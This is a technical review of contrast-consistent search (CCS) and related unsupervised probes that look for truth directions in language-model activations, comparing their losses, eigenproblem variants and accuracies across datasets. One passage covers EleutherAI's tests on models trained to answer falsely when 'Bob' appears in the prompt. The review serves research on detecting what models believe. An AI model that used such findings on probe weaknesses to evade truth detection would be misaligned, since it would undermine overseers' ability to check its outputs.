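Keeping the run with the lowest loss helps only if low loss predicts high accuracy. Burns and colleagues made the same assumption when they chose between a model's encoder and decoder. For UnifiedQA, this led them to choose the encoder, whose probe did very badly on BoolQ in Fry and colleagues' test.

Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes per experiment and reported all of them to see how robust the method is, whereas Burns and colleagues reported the best of ten. Farquhar and colleagues also turned off weight decay and used a learning rate of 0.001 for their largest model. The two papers' CCS results are therefore not directly comparable.

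### Sign ambiguity

In the toy example, w = (0, −2) has the same loss as w = (0, 2). The first probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.88, and it also gets the arithmetic example wrong. Both probes separate the true texts from the false ones perfectly, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true.

For any probe, reversing the signs of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, which leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. The original loss may change a little because it is biased towards low probabilities, but this bias gives no information about which answers are correct.

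To handle this in their evaluations, Burns and colleagues score both ways of labelling the two groups true and false on the test set and report the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues do much the same and call this step truth-disambiguation. A probe that is right on 30% of the questions is therefore reported as 70% accurate. As Roger points out, choosing the higher score uses one bit of information from the test labels, so the reported accuracy is not entirely label-free.

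This one bit raises the accuracy expected by chance, because no probe can score below 50% under this rule. A probe that answered 400 test questions by tossing a coin would score about 52% on average. Untrained probes score much higher, because a random direction usually points slightly towards or away from the true statements, and the rule turns both cases into an accuracy above 50%. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random probes averaged 64%, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for a supervised probe. Roger therefore recommends comparing CCS with untrained probes instead of random guessing.

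Researchers using CCS on questions without known answers still have to determine the sign. A few labelled questions might be enough. Burns and colleagues propose a way to do it without labels, using conjunctions (statements joined by "and"). Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22+59 is 237" in the other. If the probe has separated true from false, exactly one of these statements is true, so "Cats are mammals and 22+59 is 237" must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false group. A disjunction, the same two statements joined by "or", must be true, so its group is the true one. The whole probe has a single sign, so researchers could take a majority vote over many such sentences, and the probe would only need to place more than half of them correctly.

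This requires the model to evaluate compound statements and the probe's direction to work for them too. Every conjunction built this way is false, so centring them as a separate group would subtract the difference that the researcher wants to read. One remedy would be to include some true conjunctions by also combining statements from the same group.

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, took up the idea and used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. *CCS on compound sentences* tested whether probes can handle compound statements, using answers from TruthfulQA. CCS probes trained on single answers from Llama 2 70B were 75.9% accurate on single answers, 74.8% on pairs joined by "and", and 63.8% on pairs joined by "or". For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 75.9%, 75.0% and 61.0%. Untrained probes scored between 55% and 65%, so the trained probes were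 barely better than random on disjunctions. This suggests that conjunctions are the safer choice, though the experiment did not test whether the probe's sign carries over from single to compound answers.

The post attributes the poor result for "or" to its two meanings, since "A or B" sometimes excludes the case where both are true. The ambiguity wouldn't matter for finding the sign, because only one of the two statements is supposed to be true.

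Conjunctions could also go into the loss itself. *CCS on compound sentences* proposes, but does not test, the extra term

[p(A and B) − p(A) p(B)]²,

which treats the two statements as independent. It would settle the sign during training. If A is true and B is false, a probe with the groups swapped gives A a probability near 0, B a probability near 1, and their false conjunction a probability near 1, so the term is close to its maximum of 1. Burns at first doubted that such constraints could replace the confidence term, but later thought they had a reasonable chance of doing so.

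### CRC-TPC

Since the answers from CCS depend only on the difference between the two activations of a pair, one could look for a direction in these differences directly. Burns and colleagues call this approach contrastive representation clustering (CRC). In its simplest version, CRC-TPC, the direction is the top principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. With

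dᵢ = h̃ᵢ⁺ − h̃ᵢ⁻

for each question i, CRC-TPC finds the w of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) Σ (w · dᵢ)².

The differences already average zero because both groups are centred. The solution is the eigenvector of the matrix (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ with the largest eigenvalue. Standard software computes it directly, so there is no learning rate and the result does not depend on a random starting point. The predicted answer is "Yes" when w · d is positive, as in CCS.

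The reasoning is that, after centring, the main difference left within a pair should be that one text is true and the other false. In the toy example, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the top principal component is either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so CRC-TPC has the same sign ambiguity as CCS.

CRC-TPC is related to CCS but need not reach the same solution, because it uses only the differences between paired activations, whereas the consistency term in CCS also depends on what the two activations have in common. Burns and colleagues mention another weakness of CRC-TPC, which is that a network could store one property at a larger scale in its activations and compensate in the next layer. The network would behave the same, but the top principal component might then follow that property.

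Burns and colleagues therefore tried a second version, bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, one on either side of zero. It minimises the ratio of within-group variance to total variance, which doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled. This minimisation has no closed-form solution, so they went back to a gradient-based optimiser with 20 random starts.

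## Which directions the CCS loss prefers

Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any yes/no property of the questions, however irrelevant to the answers, there is a probe that predicts the property and has the lowest possible CCS loss. The loss itself therefore doesn't support Burns and colleagues' expectation that few features other than truth would give confident, opposite probabilities to the two texts of a contrast pair. If CCS finds truth, the explanation must be the structure of the model's activations and how training searches them.

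### Any property of the questions can have zero loss

Take the property "the question contains a digit", and let f be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem uses the probe

p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f.

| Question | Correct answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 1 | No |
| Are snakes mammals? | No | 0 | 1 | No |
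| Is 2+2=4? | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 1 | 0 | Yes |

In every row the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The averaged prediction is ½[f + 1 − (1 − f)] = f, so the probe predicts "Yes" whenever the question contains a digit. It gets half of these questions right with either sign. A probe that got all four right would also have a loss of zero.

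A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them. The second theorem therefore applies to any CCS probe, however imperfect, and any classifier g. To construct a new probe, keep the original's two probabilities on questions where it agrees with g, and replace each probability p with 1 − p on the rest. The new probe answers every question as g does and has the same symmetric loss as the original.

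For example, flipping probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7 changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the symmetric loss at 0.05. Sign ambiguity is the special case in which one flips every question at once. One can flip any subset of the questions, so 1,000 questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers with the same loss. With labels, only one of these sets would match the training data.

### What a linear probe can express

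Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems show that these probes exist as functions from texts to probabilities, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

In the digit example, the probe has to give "Is 2+2=4? Yes" a high probability and "Is 2+2=4? No" a low one, although both texts contain a digit. If the activations encode the digit in the same way in both texts, the digit adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of w · (h̃⁺ − h̃⁻). A linear probe can predict whether the question contains a digit only if the activations also encode the combination of that property with the answer word, for example whether a text either contains a digit and ends in "Yes" or contains no digit and ends in "No".

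Truth has the same form. A text is true if the correct answer is "Yes" and the text ends in "Yes", or if the correct answer is "No" and the text ends in "No". Computing this combination helps a language model predict what follows, while computing the corresponding combination for digits helps much less. So the restriction to linear probes, rather than the loss, probably excludes many irrelevant properties.

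The restriction excludes much less on a small training set. For example, 600 questions in a single wording give 1,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each. There is then almost always some w that tracks any given property that varies among these questions with very low loss, for the same reason that a supervised probe can fit arbitrary labels. A probe using this w would predict the property on new questions only if the activations encoded it.

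Which expressible probe CCS learns depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. Farquhar and colleagues see no argument that any of these favours truth, and in their experiments CCS sometimes learned an irrelevant property that they had added to the texts.

### Removing one term at a time

The two terms of the loss may still favour some expressible directions over others. To find out which, Schouten and Bloem removed one term at a time and trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which ordinary CCS works well and 30 random starting points per dataset. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

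| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

The confidence term alone does almost as well as the full loss, although it does not require the two texts to get opposite answers. Without the confidence term, accuracy falls to between 60% and 70%, about what Fry and colleagues' untrained probes achieved on other models.

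The last column tests the stated reason for the confidence term, which is to prevent the useless solution where every probability is 0.5. A linear probe without an offset can reach that solution if its w shrinks to zero or points in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem blocked both routes by fixing the length of w at 1 and removing those directions. This barely helped, so the confidence term must have another effect too.

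The consistency term also helps, by making accuracy on the film reviews vary less across starting points. The standard deviation was 9 percentage points with the confidence term alone, compared with less than 1 for the full loss.

### A preference for high variance

The confidence term is small when at least one of the two scores is far from zero. A w of fixed length gives large scores when it points along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem checked this by measuring how much of each learned w lies within the first few principal components of the activations. On the film reviews, almost none of w lay within these components when probes were trained with consistency alone. Probes trained with confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component, and ordinary CCS probes fell in between.

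When both scores in a contrast pair are small, σ(z) is roughly ½ + z/4, so the consistency term is roughly the square of their sum divided by 16. The term can therefore be small because the scores are opposite or because both are close to zero. The following example compares the scores that three possible directions give to one contrast pair, using the symmetric loss.

| Scores | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss | Squared sum ÷ sum of squares |
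|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 0.0052 | 0.0022 | 0.0074 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.2256 | 0.2281 | 2 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.0723 | 0.0723 | 0 |

The consistency term is lower for logits of 0.1 and 0.1 than for 3 and −2, even though the first two are equal and the second two are nearly opposite. The confidence term reverses this ranking, but it also makes the total loss higher for 1 and −1, which are exactly opposite, than for 3 and −2. Tripling the length of w would turn 1 and −1 into 3 and −3 and remove this disadvantage, but training starts with a short w and weight decay discourages long ones. Directions with more variance therefore have an advantage early in training.

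Schouten and Bloem conclude that the goal should be relative contrast consistency, where the sum of the two scores is small compared with the scores themselves. The last column measures this, and is 0 for exactly opposite scores, 2 for identical ones, and unchanged if all the scores double. They regard the confidence term as a rough substitute. It steers CCS away from directions where the sums are small only because the scores are small, but it also makes CCS favour prominent features over less prominent ones.

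### Replacing gradient descent with an eigenproblem

If relative contrast is the goal, one can solve for it directly. For a direction w of length 1, define two quantities over the n contrast pairs:

V = (1/n) Σ [(w · h̃⁺)² + (w · h̃⁻)²]

K = (2/n) Σ (w · h̃⁺)(w · h̃⁻)

V is the variance of the scores, added up over the "Yes" and "No" texts. K is negative when the two texts of a pair tend to get scores of opposite sign, and positive when they tend to get the same sign. Expanding the squares gives the average squared sum and the average squared difference of the scores:

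S = V + K and D = V − K.

A good direction has a small S relative to V, or equivalently a large D relative to V. The comparison can be a difference or a ratio, and Schouten and Bloem try both.

With a difference, one minimises S − V, which is just K. One could also maximise D − V, but that is −K, so the result is the same. The best w solves

Mw = νw, with M = −(1/n) Σ (h̃⁺h̃⁻ᵀ + h̃⁻h̃⁺ᵀ),

and is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue ν. Schouten and Bloem call this Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC).

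With a ratio, one minimises S/V = 1 + K/V. The equation becomes

Mw = νAw, with A = (1/n) Σ (h̃⁺h̃⁺ᵀ + h̃⁻h̃⁻ᵀ),

and ν is now −K/V, which lies between −1 and 1. This is Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC). Standard software solves both equations directly.

DRC doesn't entirely remove the preference for variance, because −K still grows with the size of the scores. A pair with scores of 3 and −3 contributes nine times as much as one with 1 and −1. RRC treats the two pairs alike, but like linear discriminant analysis, it has difficulty with small datasets. If there are fewer pairs than numbers in an activation, some directions make every sum in the training set zero by coincidence.

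CRC-TPC, the label-free method that takes the top principal component of the differences, maximises D = V − K. It therefore favours directions that give opposite scores, but also directions with high variance, whether or not that variance is related to the contrast.

Schouten and Bloem had hoped to find one vector that separates true from false and another that moves an activation from one to the other, but each version yields a single vector for both roles. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if both texts of a pair share the nuisance, RRC gives the separating direction (1, −1), CRC-TPC gives the moving direction (1, 0), and DRC gives a compromise of roughly (1, −0.62).

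The table compares the methods on some of their datasets, again in per cent. The CCS figures are medians of the 30 runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Dataset and token | CCS | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities, full stop | 98 (98–99) | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92 (92–92) | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 93 (92–93) | 53 | 93 | 93 |
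| SNLI, answer | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| SNLI, full stop | 85 (81–93) | 81 | 87 | 87 |

DRC and RRC match CCS almost exactly where CCS is reliable. When the accuracy of CCS depends on its starting point, they score between its worst and best runs, and on SNLI at the answer token they score below its median. Solving the eigenproblem therefore removes the randomness but does not make the probe more accurate on difficult datasets.

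CRC-TPC does much worse on three datasets when the probe reads the full stop after the answer. Lower components still encode truth in these cases. The second component reaches 97% accuracy on the city statements and 92% on the Amazon reviews, and the fourth reaches 94% on the number comparisons. CRC-TPC fails because it always uses the top component, which here captures another source of variation within the pairs.

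### What the eigenvalues show

An eigenproblem gives a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two texts of a pair contrast along it. The first eigenvalue should be clearly larger than the others if the pairs isolate a single contrast, and two should stand out if the pairs differ in two ways. A gradual decline suggests that CCS has no single dominant contrast to find.

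Schouten and Bloem found one eigenvalue well above the rest for the Amazon reviews, but much more evenly spread eigenvalues for SNLI. Across their datasets, the eigenvalues were consistently more evenly spread where the accuracy of CCS varied between starting points. A plausible explanation is that several directions satisfy the loss about equally well in these cases, so the starting point determines which one CCS finds.

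The check doesn't need labels, so researchers could run it before trusting a probe on questions without known answers. It can show that there is more than one candidate direction, but not which one represents truth. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out, and the direction with the larger one tracked sentiment. Even a single dominant eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that its direction represents truth, since an irrelevant property could dominate in the same way.

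A method that returns only one direction can also miss other useful ones. Schouten and Bloem made four versions of each city statement, combining the right or wrong country with "is in" or "is not in", and looked for directions along which these versions contrast. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the version without "not" would be true, and the third by whether "not" was present.

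### How much work the contrast pairs do

If CRC-TPC usually performs about as well as CCS, the consistency loss may not be very important. Farquhar and colleagues credit this argument to Scott Emmons, who noticed the similar performance in Burns and colleagues' results. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, and CRC-TPC reached 97% to 98% of that, or between 69% and 70%. On this view, building the contrast pairs, centring the activations and taking the differences leaves mainly the difference between true and false, which almost any standard method can find.

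Farquhar and colleagues add two observations in support. At layer 30 of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CRC-TPC and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters, performed well and varied less between runs than CCS. The answers from CCS and CRC-TPC also agreed more often, in every case, than they would if the two methods made independent mistakes. For example, two probes that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. The higher agreement is only limited support, because if the model itself gets some questions wrong, any two probes that read its judgement will make the same mistakes on them, whatever loss produced the probes.

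EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, offers a reason for the similar performance of CCS and CRC-TPC. Since D = V − K, CRC-TPC already favors scores that are large and opposite, which is roughly what the confidence and consistency terms of the CCS loss reward. Both methods therefore use the logic of negation, but they weigh it differently against variance.

That weighting is what Fry and colleagues studied. They replaced the CCS loss with a simpler one, the midpoint-displacement loss:

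L = λS − (1 − λ)D,

where w has length 1 and λ is a number between 0 and 1. It rewards a large distance between the two texts of a pair (the displacement) and penalises a midpoint far from zero. Their reason for thinking that CCS makes a similar trade-off is the shape of the sigmoid, which is nearly flat for large positive or negative inputs. If a pair's midpoint is far from zero, both scores end up on the same flat part, and the two probabilities are almost equal even if the scores are far apart.

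Substituting V and K gives L = (2λ − 1)V + K, which shows how the methods relate:

| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| CRC-TPC (λ = 0) | K − V |
| DRC (λ = ½) | K |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ close to 1 | K + V, with a slight reward for displacement |
| RRC | K / V |

Fry and colleagues looked for the λ closest to CCS by comparing the direction each λ gives with those of 20 CCS probes, on five datasets and four sets of activations from three models. The best λ was always between 0.90 and 0.99. At these values, the average cosine similarity with CCS was 0.63. This is fairly close, since CCS probes from different starting points had a similarity of 0.78 with one another. CRC-TPC reached only 0.17.

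This is compatible with Schouten and Bloem, even though a λ close to 1 puts nearly all the weight on keeping the midpoint small and very little on variance. Many directions have a small midpoint, and the remaining weight on displacement helps to choose among them. If the lowest possible value of S/D is ρ, the direction that achieves it also minimises the midpoint-displacement loss at λ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a ratio of 0.02 corresponds to λ = 0.98. Because S + D = 2V, minimising S/D is the same as minimising S/V, which is what RRC does. Values of λ close to 1 are therefore expected if CCS roughly maximises relative contrast.

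Fry and colleagues also chose λ for accuracy instead of similarity to CCS. The average test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Activations | CCS | CRC-TPC | λ chosen to match CCS | λ chosen for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 69 | 74 | 69 | 74 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 83 | 75 | 82 | 82 |
| DeBERTa | 77 | 86 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-Neo | 55 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Average | 71 | 73 | 72 | 76 |

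The choice between the CCS and CRC-TPC losses matters in individual cases, even if neither is better overall. Their average accuracies are close, as in Burns and colleagues' results, because differences of about eight points in opposite directions largely cancel out. Some differences are much larger. On DeBERTa's activations for AG News, a dataset of news articles to sort by topic, CCS scored 50% and CRC-TPC 83%. On the Amazon reviews, with the decoder of UnifiedQA, CCS scored 94% and CRC-TPC 77%.

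Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, so the gain over CCS in the last column is not available to someone without labels, although they suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough. They agree with Emmons's main point, that CCS works because of the contrast pairs. Schouten and Bloem's results at the full stop suggest one limit to this argument. Every method there used the same contrast pairs, and three of the four found truth on datasets where CRC-TPC was close to chance.

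### Adding more constraints

If too many features satisfy negation consistency, an obvious response is to require more. EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, combines four criteria, whose initials make up its name:

- Variance: scores should differ between statements.
- Invariance: paraphrases of a statement should get similar scores.
- Negative covariance: a statement and its negation should get opposite scores.
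- Supervision: where labels exist, the average true and average false statement should be far apart.

Each criterion corresponds to a matrix, and VINC-S adds the four matrices with adjustable weights. The solution is again the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If only the supervised criterion has weight, this gives the difference in means. With equal weights on variance and negative covariance and none on the others, it gives CRC-TPC. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) provides a software package that includes VINC, the label-free version, which trains faster than CCS.

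EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 models that had learned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did. It trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether they could detect the truth on harder questions with "Bob". The best VINC-S settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. This small advantage may be partly luck, because these were the best of many settings. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

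On average across layers, the negative covariance criterion made the probes worse, although negation consistency was the original idea behind CCS. The variance criterion helped, although the researchers had suspected it wouldn't because they saw no principled reason for it. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. All these effects were small. The test was also poorly suited to contrast pairs, because the probes read the activations at the answer token instead of the last token of the prompt, and those activations were unlike the ones in the models' special training.

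Paraphrase invariance excludes some irrelevant properties, such as whether a question contains a digit, which can change when "2" becomes "two". But Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding consistency requirements will ever be enough. Representing what various people and groups believe can help a model predict internet text, and a person's beliefs are usually consistent under negation and paraphrase too. A probe for what a certain political group thinks could therefore pass every such test.

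### Twenty directions, or one

Even if CCS finds truth on a dataset, the direction it finds may not be unique. *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* tests this, using an idea Roger credits to Nora Belrose. He trained up to 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

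When Roger trained on all datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Combinations of these directions often worked well too. Including or omitting each of the 20 already gives 2²⁰ candidates, about a million. Roger concludes that it may be hard to determine which one corresponds to the model's beliefs, whereas Burns had hoped that only a few candidates would remain.

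In a reply to the post, Burns accepts the results but disputes this conclusion. He argues that if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes can separate them. The probes then have different directions but give the same answers, so they are equivalent for his purposes. It would matter if the probes disagreed about which statements are true.

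Another of Roger's experiments supports this reading. He removed one direction, the difference in means, from all activations by subtracting each activation's component along it. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. When he instead removed the direction CCS had found, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

Roger gives an example of how both results can hold. Suppose all true statements have the activation (1, 1) and all false ones have (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each separates the statements perfectly. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which the other direction still separates. Removing the component along the difference in means, which points along (1, 1), moves every statement to (0, 0). Perpendicular probes can therefore rely on the same information, contrary to the post's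 summary, which describes them as using completely different information.

Burns thinks the experiment suggests that there is just one truth-like feature, which CCS uses without finding its exact direction. He proposes using CCS to sort the statements into two groups and then taking the difference in means between them, which would still require no labels.

Other commenters argue that the result of the removal experiment has more to do with linear algebra than with language models. If a probe with direction w predicts some property well, multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a direction whose removal leaves the activations uncorrelated with the probe's score. Sadeghi and Becker use the same multiplication to get from a classifier's direction to the difference in means. The removal should therefore make most linear probes fail on most data, although Roger points to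 counterexamples in which outliers distort the means.

Roger and Burns also disagree about the loss on test questions, which was sometimes higher than that of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Roger takes this as a sign that the directions aren't very truth-like, and recommends more training data or stronger regularisation. Burns cares more about accuracy than loss, and adds that a method without labels can always include the questions of interest in its training data. That would lower the loss on those questions, but Farquhar and colleagues' theorems show that a low loss proves little. A probe can reach one without tracking truth when there are few questions and many dimensions.

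Their disagreement over the 20 probes would be easier to resolve by comparing the probes' answers than their directions. If all 20 make the same mistakes, they are probably the same classifier in effect, as Burns suspects. If they are equally accurate but wrong about different questions, they are several different classifiers, and the CCS loss is little help in choosing among them.

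## Accuracy of the two methods on standard datasets

A supervised linear probe is clearly more accurate than CCS on average, but the gap depends heavily on the model, the dataset and the activations used. There is almost no gap on the easiest datasets. On some harder ones, CCS does little better than guessing, or does well only from certain initializations.

### The original comparison

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019 to 2021, so their numbers are now mainly a historical baseline. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which process text but don't write it. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine an encoder with a decoder. Only GPT-J works purely by predicting text from left to right, as the Llama models in later experiments do.

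The ten datasets cover six kinds of task:

- whether a review is positive (IMDb and Amazon)
- what a text is about (AG News and DBpedia)
- whether one text follows from another or answers it (RTE and QNLI)
- how a story continues or what caused an event (Story Cloze and COPA)
- yes-no questions about a passage (BoolQ)
- everyday physical common sense (PIQA)

In these datasets, "true" often means the right answer to a task rather than a fact about the world. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 for COPA), with equal numbers of each answer, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They used 8 to 13 prompt wordings for each dataset.

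Burns and colleagues also compared the probes with zero-shot answers, obtained by asking the model a question and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so a calibrated version moves the threshold until each answer is chosen half the time. Calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, though it relies on the datasets being balanced. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions directly, so Burns and colleagues trained them further on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and fitted CCS to these versions.

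The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and wordings. The last column is the difference between logistic regression and CCS in percentage points.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 7.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 7.7 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
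| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 12.5 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 12.9 |

The averages leave out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets, and even some of the test questions.

On average, CCS got 28.8% of the questions wrong, almost 1.8 times as many as logistic regression (16.3%). The gap was smallest on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, the two models where logistic regression did best, and largest on the two where it did worst. This fits the idea that CCS needs truth to be prominent in the activations, while a supervised probe can also use a weaker signal. However, five models are too few to establish the pattern, and T0 doesn't fit it.

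On average, CCS was 4 points more accurate than calibrated zero-shot answers, but most of this advantage came from T5. Without T5, the advantage was less than 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS was less accurate. The accuracy of CCS varied less across wordings than that of calibrated zero-shot answers, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. Logistic regression varied least, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

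### Transfer between datasets

A probe could do well on one dataset by relying on a quirk of that dataset, such as one answer word being correct more often. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. On most datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the dataset itself. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2% without transfer. Burns and colleagues speculate that the activations for right and wrong answers differ especially clearly on easy tasks, which would make these tasks good training data.

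A single probe can also cover many tasks. Training CCS on all ten datasets at once raised average accuracy by an insignificant 0.3 points, but raised T0's accuracy from 77.6% to 84.8%. In *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Roger likewise found that one CCS probe for all datasets was about as accurate as a separate probe for each. He concludes that CCS finds some property that the datasets share, but not necessarily what the model believes.

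The transfer test was easier than it sounds because Burns and colleagues centred the activations separately for each dataset, which removed differences in mean activation between datasets. They also chose the better sign for each test set, so a probe that put true answers on the positive side for film reviews and on the negative side for stories would score well on both. The transfer results therefore show that a similar direction separates right from wrong answers on different tasks, but a user would also need to know that the sign stays the same.

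### Why 50% is the wrong floor

The choice of sign also lifts untrained probes above 50%, sometimes by a lot. Roger tested randomly initialized CCS probes without training them, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. He used only datasets on which supervised probes do very well, so this figure is not typical of harder tasks.

An idealised case helps to explain such a high number. Suppose the correct answer accounts for a share r of the total variance in the differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻, and the rest is noise spread evenly over thousands of directions. A random direction, with the better sign, then has an average accuracy of

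½ + arcsin(√r) / π.

This gives 53% when r is 1%, 60% when r is 10% and 75% when r is 50%. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe along the right direction would be almost perfect in all three cases. The accuracy of random probes therefore depends on how prominent truth is in the activations, and is weak evidence of how well the best probe could do.

Burns replied that Roger's result supports the claim that truth is often a prominent feature. He doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA's training on question answering should make truth especially prominent. He also recalled results close to chance in one earlier test. He objected to Roger's description of the improvement from training as not huge, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy reduces the number of errors by a factor of five.

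CCS does less well in Fry and colleagues' averages, which cover a wider range of models and datasets. Its improvement over 50% accuracy is 57% as large as that of supervised probes. Over the 64% accuracy that their random probes reached, its improvement is only 30% as large.

Choosing the sign on the training set instead wouldn't lower this floor much. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), uses training labels to set the sign of its CCS probe, which stops the test labels from influencing the score. But a random direction that is mostly wrong on the training set will usually be mostly wrong on the test set too, so reversing it helps almost as much as choosing the sign on the test set would.

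Superficial properties of the text can also raise the score that a supervised probe could reach without detecting truth. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), whose methods include logistic regression and CCS, checks how well answer length alone predicts whether an answer is a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.511 on FaithDial and 0.546 on TruthfulQA, but 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue, a set of 20,000 conversational answers. The paper's probes did far better, so length can't explain most of their accuracy.

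### Datasets and starting points

The accuracy of CCS varies a lot between datasets, which an average over ten of them doesn't show. The table shows this variation in Schouten and Bloem's runs on Llama-2-7b, which used 30 starting points per dataset. It gives the mean accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation across starting points, for probes that read the activation at the answer word and for probes that read it at the full stop after it.

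| Dataset | Answer word | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

On the first three datasets, which contain Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, CCS at the answer word is so accurate that labels could improve it by at most one point. It is nearly as accurate on reviews. CCS is either unreliable or close to chance on EntailmentBank, SNLI and RTE, which all test whether a statement follows from other text.

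On SNLI at the answer word, single runs ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy, and the median was much higher than the mean. This suggests that most runs found a good direction while a sizeable minority ended up near chance. EntailmentBank at the full stop shows the same pattern, with a median of 93% and a worst run of 48%. For such datasets, neither the mean nor the best run is a good guide to what to expect from a single run.

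CCS does poorly on RTE and COPA from almost every starting point, so restarts wouldn't help much. Schouten and Bloem did not fit supervised probes, but some of their other results suggest that the activations contain more information than CCS finds. On RTE at the answer word, the second principal component of the differences classifies 68% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 54% for CCS. On COPA, the second direction from their eigenproblem reaches about 70%, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs. However, choosing the second direction requires labels, and with labels one could probably fit an even better probe directly.

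### Layers and tokens

The comparison also depends on which layer the probe reads. Burns and colleagues found that CCS worked better on the middle layers than on the last layer in two models, T5 and UnifiedQA. Their main results use the last layer, so they understate the accuracy CCS could reach on these two models.

In the main tests, the last token was part of the answer, but CCS can also work when it isn't. In one test, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa without the extra MNLI training and put the word "positive" or "negative" at the start of an Amazon review, so that the probe read an activation at the end of the review. CCS was 93.7% accurate, about the same as with the standard format, while the model's own outputs at that position were 71.6% accurate after calibration.

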